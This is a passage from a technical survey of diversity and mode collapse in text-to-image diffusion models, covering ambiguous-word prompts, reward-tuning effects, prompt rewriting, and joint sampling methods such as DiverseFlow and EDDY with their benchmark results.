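| Lighting and tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.316 |

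Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style score, and the second reward recovered much of the loss. SRPO improved on the original model in three of the four scores. Tuning therefore doesn't always cause collapse, and both the reward and the method matter. These prompts explicitly asked for different things, so the scores partly measure whether a model follows instructions. They don't show how much its images vary between seeds for one prompt.

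Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward network, which gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt calls for another style. Their Flow-GRPO results fit this explanation. The HPS-v2.1 reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while the GenEval score, which measures how well images follow prompts, fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) tuned a model of celebrity faces to maximise an aesthetic score and compared 1,000 images from before and after. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and the new images clustered tightly around the original image with the highest score. Barceló and colleagues also started images with the tuned network and finished them with the original one, and found that changes to the early, noisy steps had the largest effect. Much of the diversity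 lost in distillation was also lost in those steps.

Tuning a model on people's preferences between pairs of images can have a similar effect. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method for this tuning, produced less varied images than the method the paper proposes, and that the gap widened as training continued.

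### Long prompts and memorised images

A longer prompt can narrow the output more than its wording requires. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* took prompts of 250 to 450 words and generated six images each from the first sentence, the first three sentences and the whole prompt. In every model tested, the Vendi score fell as the prompt grew. In one example, adding details such as soft daylight and a shimmering silk gown also made the backgrounds and hairstyles more alike, although the prompt didn't specify either.

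The paper explains the fall with entropy, arguing that added details can only make the image more predictable. That is true on average over all possible details, but a particular detail can have the opposite effect. If "A famous boxer" gives 98% dogs, adding "on an old poster" might bring dogs and human boxers closer to an even split. The argument also doesn't show how much the range of hairstyles should have narrowed. Photographs of silk gowns may tend to show certain hairstyles, so the model could be following its training data. Telling this apart from a real coverage failure would require a reference set of photographs that fit the long prompt.

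Some prompts give almost the same image on every seed because the model has memorised a training example. In an example from Morshed and Boddeti, two of four independent images for the prompt "VAN GOGH CAFE TERASSE copy.jpg" copied a training picture. Earlier research links memorisation to duplicates in the training set. If the same picture appears hundreds of times with one caption, a model that always returns it for that caption is matching the data, although a user may have wanted something new.

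*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such prompts are concentrated among training examples with unusually low loss, where the network predicts the noise especially well. The prompts also differ between models, as those that collapsed in Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaved differently in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and vice versa. Huang and colleagues use this to identify copied models by checking whether a suspect model collapses on the same prompts as the original. The pattern was still detectable after further training, so a model built from an older one can inherit its memorised images.

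## What do prompts with several meanings reveal?

Differences in variety between sets of images are often hard to see. Morshed and Boddeti first tried their sampling method on ordinary captions, such as one about a woman with a cake and a child in a high chair. The measured distance between the images increased, but they looked about as varied as before.

They therefore switched to polysemous prompts, which contain a word or phrase with several distinct meanings. For "A letter", a tester can name two modes before generating any images, a written message and a character of the alphabet, and anyone can easily tell them apart. Testers then don't have to find the modes by clustering images, but this approach assumes that each meaning forms its own cluster in the data.

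Linguists use "polysemy" more narrowly. *MUCAR* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous language, uses it only for related meanings and calls words with unrelated meanings homonyms. The distinction matters little here, as long as the meanings look different in an image.

### The 30-word test

Morshed and Boddeti asked a language model for 50 nouns with several meanings and picked 30 whose meanings were clearly distinct. They then checked whether 100 independent images of each word showed more than one meaning. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Stable Diffusion 3 (2024).

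| More than one meaning found by | Words |
|---|---|
| Both models | crane, letter, horn, nail, file, club |
| Only Stable Diffusion 1.5 | boxer, buck, seal, mint |
| Only Stable Diffusion 3 | bolt, palm, pitcher |
| Neither model | bat, mouse, chest, ruler, ball, ring, deck, nut, bow, pupil, fan, anchor, iron, bank, glass, pen, spring |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed several meanings for 10 of the 30 words and Stable Diffusion 3 for 9. The newer model was no better overall, but the two models differed on seven words, including "boxer".

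The standard was lenient, because a word passed whether its meanings split evenly or 99 to 1. Both models still failed on about two thirds of the words. Sampling images jointly raised the number of words that passed to 15 and 13, so the models could produce at least some of the missing meanings.

Some failures are more serious than others. Few people who ask for "a pen" want an enclosure for pigs, and the word "a" rules out some meanings, such as glass as a material. The results for "a spring" are more worrying because both models drew only the season, although the phrase more naturally means a metal coil or a source of water.

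### Missing meanings and rarely chosen ones

Both models also failed on "a mouse", drawing the animal but never the computer device. A sample of 100 images can easily miss a meaning that appears 1% or 2% of the time, so this result doesn't show whether the models can draw the device at all.

A clear prompt such as "a computer mouse" can help show why a model fails to draw the device when given only "mouse". If the model draws the device from the clear prompt, it has learned what the device looks like, and the problem lies in how it handles the word "mouse" alone. If it still fails, it probably never learned to draw the device. The results for the 30 words don't include this check, so they don't show how many failures have each cause.

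If a model generated a computer mouse when the prompt clearly asked for one, that would not prove it had any chance of generating one from "a mouse". The same limit applies to the military planes that Teotia and colleagues requested.

Several experiments have brought out a second meaning in other ways. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues changed "a photo of a bat" to "a photo of a bat and a ball". A stick-like object replaced the animal, and the network's attention map linked this object to the word "bat". *Follow the Flow* (2025) replaced the model's internal representation of the ambiguous word with one for the intended meaning and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. According to a vision-language model, the images showed the intended meaning 95% of the time.

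Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied the internal activity of FLUX.1 [schnell], a 2024 model that makes an image in four steps. They trained helper networks to break this activity into features that each respond to something recognisable, such as wings or sports equipment. For the prompt "a bat", features for the animal and for baseball were active at the same time, but all five images showed the animal.

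They then strengthened five features linked to words such as "batter" and "glove". Across ten prompts with three seeds each, the baseball meaning appeared in 33% of images at a moderate setting and 70% at a much stronger one. The network clearly represented the second meaning and could draw it. The experiment is weaker evidence of how rarely the model does so unaided, because five draws cannot rule out a rate as high as 45%.

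### Both meanings in one picture

The opposite failure is an entangled image, which mixes two meanings of the prompt. Morshed and Boddeti got a coin embossed with a deer's head for "A buck", which can mean a male deer or a dollar, and a coin decorated with mint leaves for "A mint". Joint sampling produced both images, but Morshed and Boddeti attribute the mixing to the underlying models.

Entangled images make modes harder to count. The coin with the deer's head could count as a deer, as money, as both or as neither. If it counts as both, the model has full coverage of the prompt, even though a user who wanted an ordinary dollar would still not have one.

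White and Cotterell (2022) proposed an explanation in *Schrödinger's Bat*. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to turn each word of the prompt into a vector, and they argue that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of the vectors for its meanings, which they call a superposition. A translation program may represent "bat" with a similar mixture, but it has to output one French word, which limits it to one meaning. A diffusion model uses the whole vector at every denoising step, so both meanings can affect the image.

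To test the idea, they first averaged the encodings of two unambiguous prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated 30 images from each average. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. This shows that the model can draw two concepts from one combined encoding. But 41.5% is not a typical rate, because the results cover only pairs that had already worked, whereas "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal.

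Next, they edited the vectors of ambiguous words. They wrote matching phrases such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and used the differences between the vectors for "bat" to estimate a direction for each meaning. In a test of six words, removing one direction and adding the other shifted the images towards the chosen meaning.

This is good evidence that the encoding contains a contribution from each meaning. This mixture doesn't fully explain entangled images, because most ambiguous prompts produce images that show only one meaning at a time. In FLUX.1 [schnell], both meanings of "bat" were active but only the animal appeared. Superposition makes a mixed image possible, but something else must determine whether the image shows one meaning or both.

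Context can determine which meaning a model uses before it starts generating the image. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, studied four models that handle both text and images. They wrote sentences that used the same word twice with different meanings, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. They then took the model's internal vector for each occurrence and put it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", or a similar one. Averaged over two word orders, both occurrences gave the right picture for 12.5 of the 20 words in one model and 15 in each of the others. Pictures that ignored the context would have scored about 6 to 8. These models therefore separate the meanings fairly well when the sentence contains a clue, which a prompt like "a bat" does not.

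### How common are mixed images?

In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale. Linguists reviewed 330 homonyms generated by language models and kept 171 whose meanings were common, distinct and possible to draw. Eleven openly available models each generated 50 images per word, or 94,050 in total. Crowd workers then marked which meanings each image showed.

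Only about 5% of the images showed more than one meaning. Mixed images seem to be a much smaller problem than missing meanings, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different words and models. Playground 2.5 had the highest rate of mixed images. CogView 4 had the lowest, partly because it often drew none of the listed meanings.

Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between a model's size and how often it mixes meanings in an image. White and Cotterell had suggested that larger models might do so more often, because they have room to represent unlikely meanings.

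The benchmark also showed that a list of meanings can be incomplete. "Stitch" often produced the cartoon character of that name, and "bat" often produced Batman. A tester who looks only for the animal and the baseball bat would miss the Batman mode.

Kaskov and colleagues then tested whether using a language model to expand each single-word prompt into a detailed description could reduce mixing in one image model, PixArt-alpha.

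| Share of images with more than one meaning | Single word | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by people | 5.54% | 5.03% |
| Judged by a vision-language model | 9.58% | 5.66% |

Expansion probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because people and the automatic judge disagree about it. With 8,550 images in each condition, a fall as small as the one people reported would happen by chance about 14% of the time, if the images were independent. The automatic judge found a much larger fall, but it is not very reliable. It agreed with people on about 92% of images, while a judge that never reported a mixed image would have agreed on about 95%.

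The evidence is stronger for prompts translated from another language. The Russian word for a romantic meeting becomes "date" in English, which can also mean a fruit. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 such meanings, which translate into only 17 English words. Without expansion, 50% of Playground 2.5's images showed the wrong meaning. That figure reflects the test's design more than the model, because each English prompt came from two or more Russian words, and an image that fits one is wrong for the others. When a language model expanded the Russian text before translation, the rate fell to 22%, and the share of mixed images fell from 16.5% to 8.9%. Expansion works well here because the Russian word is unambiguous, so the language model can spell out the intended meaning before translation loses it.

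### Why CLIP may place the two boxers together

An automatic test of ambiguous prompts needs a feature extractor that separates the meanings. Morshed and Boddeti compared two extractors, DINO and CLIP, in their joint sampling method, which pushes images apart in the extractor's feature space. The images made with DINO were more varied and scored higher on an automatic measure of visual appeal.

The reason may be how the extractors learn. CLIP's training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images. Photographs of an athlete and of a dog can both have captions containing "boxer", so training pulls both towards similar text. DINO learns from images alone, so a shared name has no effect on where it places the photographs.

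How strong this pull could be depends on how closely each image matches the caption. If two images each have a cosine similarity of a with the same caption, their similarity to each other is at least 2a² − 1. With a = 0.9, that minimum is 0.62, so the images would have to be fairly close. But CLIP usually gives an image and its caption a similarity of only about 0.3, which lowers the minimum to −0.82 and hardly restricts the images. Real captions also tend to contain other words, such as "puppy" or "champion", that pull the images apart.

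The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. The experiment compared the images produced with each extractor, not the distances between athletes and dogs. The two networks also differ in patch size (8 pixels wide for this version of DINO and 16 for the CLIP network), so DINO may pick up finer detail. A more direct test would compare real photographs of athletes and boxer dogs in both feature spaces.

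Kaskov and colleagues found a related weakness when they used three CLIP-like networks to score how well each image matched each meaning of its word. The scores had almost no correlation with people's judgements about mixed images. DINO can separate two groups of pictures, but it doesn't use text, so it can't identify one group as athletes. A person or a vision-language model still has to name the meanings.

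### Generators that rewrite the prompt

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an openly released image generator, reports that current systems commonly rewrite the user's prompt. In its own system, a language model reasons about an ambiguous request and rewrites it before the image model starts.

Suppose a rewriter turns "A famous boxer" into a detailed description of an athlete in a ring. The image model then never has to deal with the ambiguity. The probability of getting an athlete becomes

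P(athlete) = Σ_r P(r) × P(athlete | r)

where r runs over the possible rewrites. If every rewrite is clear, the last term is close to 0 or 1, so the weight of each meaning depends almost entirely on how often the rewriter chooses it. Changing the image seed will not bring back the other meaning if the rewrite stays the same.

Language models may well repeatedly choose the same meaning of an ambiguous prompt. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that their training pushes them towards a single confident interpretation and discourages hedging. Using one to rewrite prompts could therefore eliminate entangled images while making some meanings even less likely to appear.

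Using several different rewrites avoids this. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* splits the entropy as Jalali and colleagues do, with rewrites in place of prompts. The choice of rewrite adds one bit of variety if half the rewrites describe a dog and half an athlete, but none if there is only one rewrite.

In tests on recent generators, the variety of images depended heavily on how the system rewrote prompts. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) generated sets of ten images with GPT Image 2, MAI-Image-2.5 and FLUX.2-flex. With the user's prompt alone, GPT Image 2 had an average Vendi score below 2.4 out of a possible 10. When a language model wrote each set of prompts together, aiming for variety, the three generators averaged between 4.32 and 4.55. The paper's own method, which samples a set of attributes for each image before a language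 model composes the scene, scored 6.68 to 6.77.

Rewriting the prompt does not always help as much. *DiverseVAR* (2025) tested it on Infinity, a model that builds an image from coarse to fine, and found that it added much less variety than changing the generation process did. A detailed prompt also leaves less for the rewriter to vary.

These two papers measured general diversity, not coverage of a word's meanings. Tests with abstract words come a little closer to measuring that coverage. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT Image 2 repeated wedding rings and hearts in three independent images of "marriage", and open arms or released birds in three of "freedom". Another model's pictures showed that the words could be depicted differently. Three images are very few, though, and rings and hearts symbolize the same meaning of "marriage". *MAR-MAER* (2026) reports that its generator did well on both plausibility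 and diversity when ten people rated five images for each of 200 ambiguous prompts. But its examples, such as "the sound of silence", are also abstract ideas.

None of these results shows whether GPT Image 2 would draw both kinds of boxer. Someone could find out by repeating the 30-word test on it. They would need to record the rewritten prompts as well as the images to tell whether the language model or the image model had dropped a meaning.

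### Which mix of meanings is right?

Whether a model draws a computer mouse too rarely depends on how often it should draw one. One possible target is how often people intend each meaning when they use the word "mouse". This suits a system meant to give people what they want, but Kaskov and colleagues found no public statistics on how often each meaning of a homonym occurs and had to rely on rough estimates.

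Usage also changes with context. *How to marry a star* (2020), a study of how people infer word meanings, models the sentence "A player was holding a bat". If the only clue is that someone can hold the object, the animal and the stick are equally likely. Once "player" suggests a baseball scene, the stick becomes more likely. No single ratio of animals to sticks is therefore correct for every prompt containing "bat".

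A second possible target is the training data. This is the fairest standard for judging the training method, but it is less useful for judging the product, because captions may not reflect what users want. For example, people who photograph metal coils may rarely caption them "a spring".

Giving every meaning an equal share needs no frequency data, but the shares depend on which meanings someone lists. Images for "mint" could be split evenly between plants and coin factories, or into thirds if the list includes sweets. Equal shares also give an obscure meaning as many images as a common one.

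*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a system in which users set the target themselves by choosing what share of the images should have each attribute. The system then varies the prompts to match and checks the results with a model that describes images. This works only if the user has noticed what could vary. Some users also want the ambiguity. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) notes that people sometimes choose ambiguous words deliberately in creative work.

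Even if we knew exactly how often people intend each meaning, the best output would depend on how many images the user sees. Suppose 70% of people who type "A famous boxer" want an athlete and 30% want a dog. The table shows the chance that a user gets at least one picture with the meaning they intended.

| How the system chooses | One image | Four images |
|---|---|---|
| Always an athlete | 70% | 70% |
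| Independently, 70% athletes and 30% dogs | 58% | 92% |
| Independently, half athletes and half dogs | 50% | 94% |
| At least one of each in every batch | not possible | 100% |

Always drawing the most common meaning is the best policy when a model generates a single image, because it satisfies more people than drawing each meaning as often as people use it. The same policy is the worst in the table for a batch of four, because the three extra images show the same meaning and still don't satisfy the people who wanted a dog.

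The best ratio for independent draws also depends on the batch size. With two meanings and K images, where K is at least 2, the best ratio is the usage ratio raised to the power 1/(K − 1). In this example, the best share of athletes is 70% for two images, 57% for four and 52% for ten. The best ratio therefore matches usage for a batch of two and approaches an equal split as the batch grows.

*T-DIG* notes that image platforms typically return several pictures so that users can explore different interpretations of a prompt, but that developers usually optimise the models for the quality of a single image. A model can do well on that objective even if most of the pictures in a batch repeat the same interpretation.

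The case for covering every meaning is weaker when one of them is very rare. If only 2% of users who type "a mouse" want the device, always drawing the animal satisfies the other 98%. Making one image in every four show the device would satisfy the 2%, but it would leave everyone else with three useful images instead of four. The users who want the device can also add the word "computer" to their prompt.

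## Can images drawn jointly show modes that independent draws miss?

The prompt "A famous boxer" can mean an athlete or a dog. A batch of four images serves the most users if it always includes both, but independent draws can't guarantee that. Joint sampling generates the whole batch together and alters any half-finished image that is becoming too similar to another, without changing the trained network.

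Stopping jointly drawn images from repeating one another is enough to show common modes, but not rare ones. If athletes have a weight of 2%, a method that puts one in every batch of four must draw athletes at least 12.5 times as often as the model does by itself, so it can't preserve the model's mode weights.

### Making images repel one another

In Particle Guidance, Corso and colleagues add a push to each step of a diffusion model. The ordinary step moves a half-finished image towards more probable images, and the push moves it away from the rest of the batch:

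push on image i = −α ∇_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j)

Here k is the similarity of two images, ∇_i is the change in image i that would raise the total similarity fastest, and α sets the strength. The minus sign reverses that change, so the images become less alike.

On ten equally likely modes arranged in a circle, ten draws with this push covered nearly nine modes on average, while ten independent draws covered 6.5. It would take about 20 independent draws to cover as many. When Corso and colleagues measured similarity by the angle around the circle instead of straight-line distance, ten draws consistently covered all ten modes. That measure relied on knowing how the modes differ, which nobody fully knows for photographs.

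The choice of feature extractor plays the same role for images. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ordinary captions, the push gave more variety when it compared DINO features than when it compared the model's compressed images. In most cases, jointly drawn batches of four were also more varied than independent batches that matched their prompts equally well. Too strong a push damages the images, and jagged patterns appeared at four times the best strength.

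### DiverseFlow step by step

Adding up similarities can hide repetition, just as averaging them does. DiverseFlow, the method that Morshed and Boddeti proposed, uses a score for the whole set that is zero if any two images are identical. At each step from noise (t = 0) to image (t = 1), the program does the following:

1. It predicts each finished image by taking one large step from the half-finished one: x̂ = x + (1 − t) × v(x, t, c).
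2. It turns the predictions into feature vectors F(x̂) and fills a table L with their similarities: L_ij = exp(−h ‖F(x̂_i) − F(x̂_j)‖² / m). Here m is the median squared distance between pairs in the batch, and h is a setting.
3. It scores the set as det(L) / det(L + I), where det is the determinant and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
4. It adds a push to each image's velocity, in the direction that raises the logarithm of the score fastest: v_i + γ(t) ∇_i log(score).

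The score, det(L)/det(L + I), comes from determinantal point processes, probability models that physicists first used for particles that cannot share a state. For two images with similarity s, det(L) is 1 − s² and det(L + I) is 4 − s². A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19/3.19, or about 0.06. A similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99/3.99, or about 0.248, just below the two-image maximum of 0.25. These similarities are assumed for illustration, since with only two images, dividing by the median would fix the similarity at exp(−h). In the earlier example of four images with an average similarity of 1/3, the maximum score is 0.0625. The images score 0 if they form two identical pairs and 0.043 if every pair is equally similar.

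The last step has a plus sign, as in the second of the paper's two algorithms. The main equations have a minus sign there, which would make the images more alike, contrary to the paper's stated aim.

The program also divides the push by its own length and multiplies it by a schedule that decreases as the images near completion, so the score affects only the direction of the push.

### The quality term

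Nothing in the score so far distinguishes a good image from a smeared one. Morshed and Boddeti therefore add an optional quality term, which checks whether each half-finished image could have come from ordinary noise. The program runs the current velocity backwards to estimate the starting noise, x̂₀ = x − t × v(x, t, c), and compares its length with a limit ρ:

q = 1 if ‖x̂₀‖² ≤ ρ², and otherwise exp(−(‖x̂₀‖² − ρ²)), with a small minimum value

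Each similarity L_ij is then multiplied by q_i and q_j. In the two-image example with a similarity of 0.1, lowering one image's quality from 1 to 0.5 reduces the score from 0.25 to 0.10. Pushing an image too far from its normal path therefore lowers the score more than the added variety raises it.

The term acts almost as a hard limit on the noise's length. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a squared length of about 16,384, give or take 181, yet exceeding the limit by only 5 cuts q below 0.01. The test also ignores direction, so noise of an acceptable length can still contain a pattern that random draws almost never produce, and a good q does not guarantee a good image.

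### How many more modes DiverseFlow finds

| Test | Independent draws | DiverseFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unequal modes, ten draws | 5.6 modes | 7.1 modes |
| Ten equal modes, ten draws | 6.5 modes | 10 modes |
| 30 ambiguous words, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10 words | 15 words |
| 30 ambiguous words, Stable Diffusion 3 | 9 words | 13 words |

The networks in the unequal test had six common modes and four rare ones. With the weights from earlier examples, 15% for each common mode and 2.5% for each rare one, a model that matched the target exactly would need about 18 independent draws to show an average of 7.1 modes. The gain was largest for the two versions of flow matching designed to follow the most direct paths. Morshed and Boddeti suggest that direct paths make first-step predictions more accurate, which improves the push.

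In the test with equal modes, Particle Guidance found up to 8.8 modes when it measured similarity by straight-line distance. DiverseFlow found more, but Corso and colleagues also reached ten by using the angle instead, so a better measure of similarity can matter as much as a better score for the set.

The word test counts how many words showed more than one meaning in 100 images. With DiverseFlow, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gained "ruler", "bolt", "palm", "fan" and "iron". Stable Diffusion 3's gains included "boxer", so the model could produce the kind of boxer missing from its independent draws. A second set of independent draws would also have gained some words by luck, but it would have lost others. DiverseFlow gained nine words across the two models and lost none. If the two sampling methods were equally good, all nine changes would be gains only about once in 500 tries, assuming the nine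 results are independent.

On ImageNet, DiverseFlow restored part of the recall that guidance had removed:

| Guidance strength | Recall, independent | Recall, DiverseFlow | Precision, independent | Precision, DiverseFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Independent draws at guidance strength 2 have higher recall (0.41) and higher precision (0.77) than DiverseFlow at strength 4, without extra computation. DiverseFlow's largest gain in recall, from 0.26 to 0.38 at strength 4, is therefore not a good reason to use it. Its result at strength 2 is a better reason, because both scores are higher than those of independent draws at strength 1.5, a combination that changing the guidance alone did not produce.

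In one example of the added recall, the ordinary sampler drew four scarlet macaws from four starting noises, while DiverseFlow drew three scarlet macaws and one blue and yellow macaw from the same noises. The method has less effect when the input already fixes most of the picture. In a test that filled in masked parts of 500 face photographs, it made little difference for small masks but a clear difference for masks covering up to half of the face.

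### Variety without pushing images off course

Repulsion pushes images apart even when they are already independent draws from the right distribution, so it moves them away from that distribution. In *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*, Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026) attribute the artefacts to this. Their method, EDDY, adds a push designed to move the images without changing their distribution, much as stirring a liquid moves each drop but leaves the same amount of liquid everywhere.

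For each pair of images, let r be the direction that repulsion would push the first image and v the velocity of the second. EDDY forms the table A = v rᵀ − r vᵀ, in which every entry A_ab is the negative of A_ba. If p is the probability density of half-finished images at that moment, the push is

ψ = (1/p) div(pA)

where div measures how much a flow spreads out from each point. The push changes the density at the rate −Σ_ab ∂²(pA_ab)/∂x_a∂x_b. Every term in this sum cancels with the one that swaps a and b, so the density stays the same.

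Vinograd and colleagues prove that, under this guarantee, images that start out independent remain exactly independent, so the batch is no more varied than before. EDDY therefore starts from noises that are spread apart, using the same construction as Jia and colleagues. Once the images depend on one another, the push can create variety, but it can also shift the distribution of each image. EDDY reduces but does not remove the conflict between variety and fidelity.

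Much of EDDY's variety in practice comes from numerical error that the theory leaves out. The cancellation is exact only if the solver takes infinitely small steps, but image models take about 20 to 30 large ones. The leftover error makes the images depend on one another, which increases variety. Vinograd and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variety might disappear if the solver took smaller steps.

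They compared the methods on 2,048 captions, with four images per caption, after tuning each method to give similar variety. The table shows the middle of three settings for FLUX.1-dev. It includes CADS, which adds noise to the prompt and draws the images independently.

| | Average similarity | FID | Match to prompt | Visual appeal | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.707 | 20.5 | 25.6 | 6.43 | 25.0 |
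| Particle Guidance | 0.568 | 46.1 | 24.4 | 5.72 | 25.9 |
| DiverseFlow | 0.588 | 88.9 | 23.7 | 4.78 | 25.1 |
| EDDY | 0.564 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 5.97 | 28.7 |
| CADS | 0.575 | 27.9 | 22.5 | 6.61 | not reported |

EDDY has the best quality of the three joint methods at nearly the same similarity. CADS makes more attractive images, but they often don't match part of the prompt. For a prompt describing a chef's display of ingredients and pastries, it left out the chef and drew burgers.

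The FID column compares each method's images with independent images from the same model, not with real photographs, so a method that brought out a neglected mode would also raise this FID, even if every picture were excellent. The scores for prompt match and visual appeal don't have this problem, and they rank the three joint methods in the same order.

DiverseFlow's poor result contradicts Morshed and Boddeti, who found that its images were as visually appealing as independent draws on ambiguous prompts, while Particle Guidance produced artefacts. The two tests used different models, prompts and settings, and each group tuned the rival methods itself. EDDY's advantage over Particle Guidance is better supported, because EDDY did better on all three models tested, though by less on SDXL.

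EDDY is also slower on SDXL, taking 14 seconds per batch instead of 8. In 14 seconds, the ordinary sampler could make seven independent images instead of four, which raises the chance of seeing a mode with 10% weight from 34% to 52%. On FLUX.1-dev, the extra time that EDDY takes is too short for the ordinary sampler to make another image.

A test on five equal modes was meant to show that EDDY leaves each image's distribution almost unchanged. EDDY found more modes than Particle Guidance, and statistical tests detected no difference between its individual points and independent draws. But Particle Guidance passed the same tests. The tests also covered only where points fell around the centre of a mode. Symmetry keeps each mode's share at 20% however the method pushes points, so the experiment can't show whether EDDY preserves unequal weights.

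### Optimising the starting noise

The methods so far change the path from noise to image. Another approach leaves the path alone and searches for better starting points. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, generate four images, measure their variety and quality, and calculate how to change the four starting noises to improve both. They repeat this many times, minimising

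loss = −λ_q × average quality − λ_d × variety + λ_r × penalty on noise

where the λs set the balance. The penalty grows when the length of a noise vector becomes unusual for Gaussian noise. Each round has to trace the effect of the noise through the entire generator, so they used distilled models that need only a few steps.

The search is a batch version of the directed seed search described earlier. The next table shows results using a determinant calculated from DINOv2 features as the variety term and the preference score HPSv2 as the quality term. The comparison method, group inference, starts generating 64 images and discards the more repetitive or poorer ones as they form, until four remain.

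| | Vendi score | DreamSim distance | HPSv2 quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, independent | 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, group inference | 2.77 | 0.336 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 4.00 | 0.457 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], independent | 2.01 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], group inference | 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], optimised noise | 2.75 | 0.446 | 0.293 |

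A Vendi score of 4.00 is the highest possible for four images, but it is weak evidence because the search maximised a closely related quantity from the same features. DreamSim, which the search did not use, also rose a great deal. When people chose the more varied set, a version of the search that used pairwise DINOv2 distances beat independent draws from SDXL-Turbo on 89% of 80 prompts, according to the supplement to *It's Never Too Late*.

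In the same supplement, Particle Guidance barely raised the Vendi score on FLUX.1 [schnell], from 2.01 to 2.05. The model samples in only four steps, which gives the method few chances to push the images apart. Noise optimisation doesn't have this limitation, which is an advantage now that many image models are distilled to run in a few steps.

With SDXL-Turbo, a version of the search produced more varied images than group inference after nine rounds, which took about three seconds, while group inference took about 11. A run that reached the 150-round limit in the experiment above would take about 52 seconds. Since every round generates four new images, such a run takes at least as much computation as 600 independent draws, which would include at least one image from a mode with 0.5% weight 95% of the time. Anyone who only wants to know whether a rare mode exists could use that time for independent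 draws and have a classifier sort them. The search is more useful for producing a small set that a person can look at.

Harrington and colleagues also found a change that takes much less computation than searching. The search mostly altered the coarse structure of the noise, so they tried starting from "pink" noise, which has slightly stronger coarse structure than the usual kind. Without any search, this raised the Vendi score of independent draws from 2.00 to 2.14 for SDXL-Turbo and from 2.01 to 2.21 for FLUX.1 [schnell], with little or no loss of quality. Strengthening the coarse structure further produced patchy artefacts.

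### Keeping the noise plausible

Methods that search over the noise differ mainly in how they keep it close to the noise the generator normally receives. Shi and colleagues fix the noise vector's length and let only its coarse structure change, so their method, MoNO, needs no separate penalty for quality. MoNO makes images one at a time, steering each new one away from the features of the earlier ones. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, maximise a determinant, as DiverseFlow does, but calculate it from one-step predictions of the images and apply it only to the starting noise. A second term keeps the noise near plausible regions. They argue that a sum of pairwise similarities responds only weakly when a whole batch collapses together.

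*Initialization is Half the Battle* describes DivIn, a method that adds randomness while it moves the noise, unlike searches that settle on a single best seed. According to the paper, DivIn can be combined with methods that act later in generation.

Fixing the length of the noise vector keeps its probability density the same, because Gaussian density depends only on length, but it doesn't make the noise typical. A vector of all 1s has the same density as an ordinary draw, yet no one would ever draw it by chance. As with the directed seed search, finding an image this way doesn't show that ordinary seeds would produce similar images often enough to matter.

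### Spreading the network's internal features

In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) push apart the internal features that FLUX.1-dev calculates for each image in a batch, rather than directly changing the noise or the half-finished image. They do this at the second of the network's 57 blocks, and only during the first fifth of generation, when the overall layout forms. They then run the altered features through the same block again and mix the output with the altered version, which brings the features closer to those the network normally produces.

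The push acts inside the network, so the program doesn't have to decode a picture or run a separate feature extractor. The table compares sets of eight images. CNO is another method that optimises the starting noise.

| | Time (seconds) | Vendi score | DreamSim distance | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1.59 | 2.77 | 0.27 | 32.4 |
| Particle Guidance | 2.94 | 3.16 | 0.31 | 32.2 |
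| CNO | 1.75 | 3.46 | 0.39 | 32.0 |
| Feature self-guidance | 1.70 | 3.57 | 0.40 | 32.1 |
| Group inference, 8 of 64 | 2.86 | 3.37 | 0.35 | 32.5 |
| Group inference, 8 of 128 | 4.55 | 3.61 | 0.37 | 32.4 |

Feature self-guidance takes only 7% longer than independent draws, so it offers the best trade-off between variety and time in the table if a slightly weaker match to the prompt is acceptable. Group inference with 128 candidates is about as varied and matches the prompt better, but it takes almost three times as long as independent draws. None of the columns measures artefacts. In a small study with 15 volunteers and 20 comparisons, participants found the self-guided images more varied and of competitive quality.

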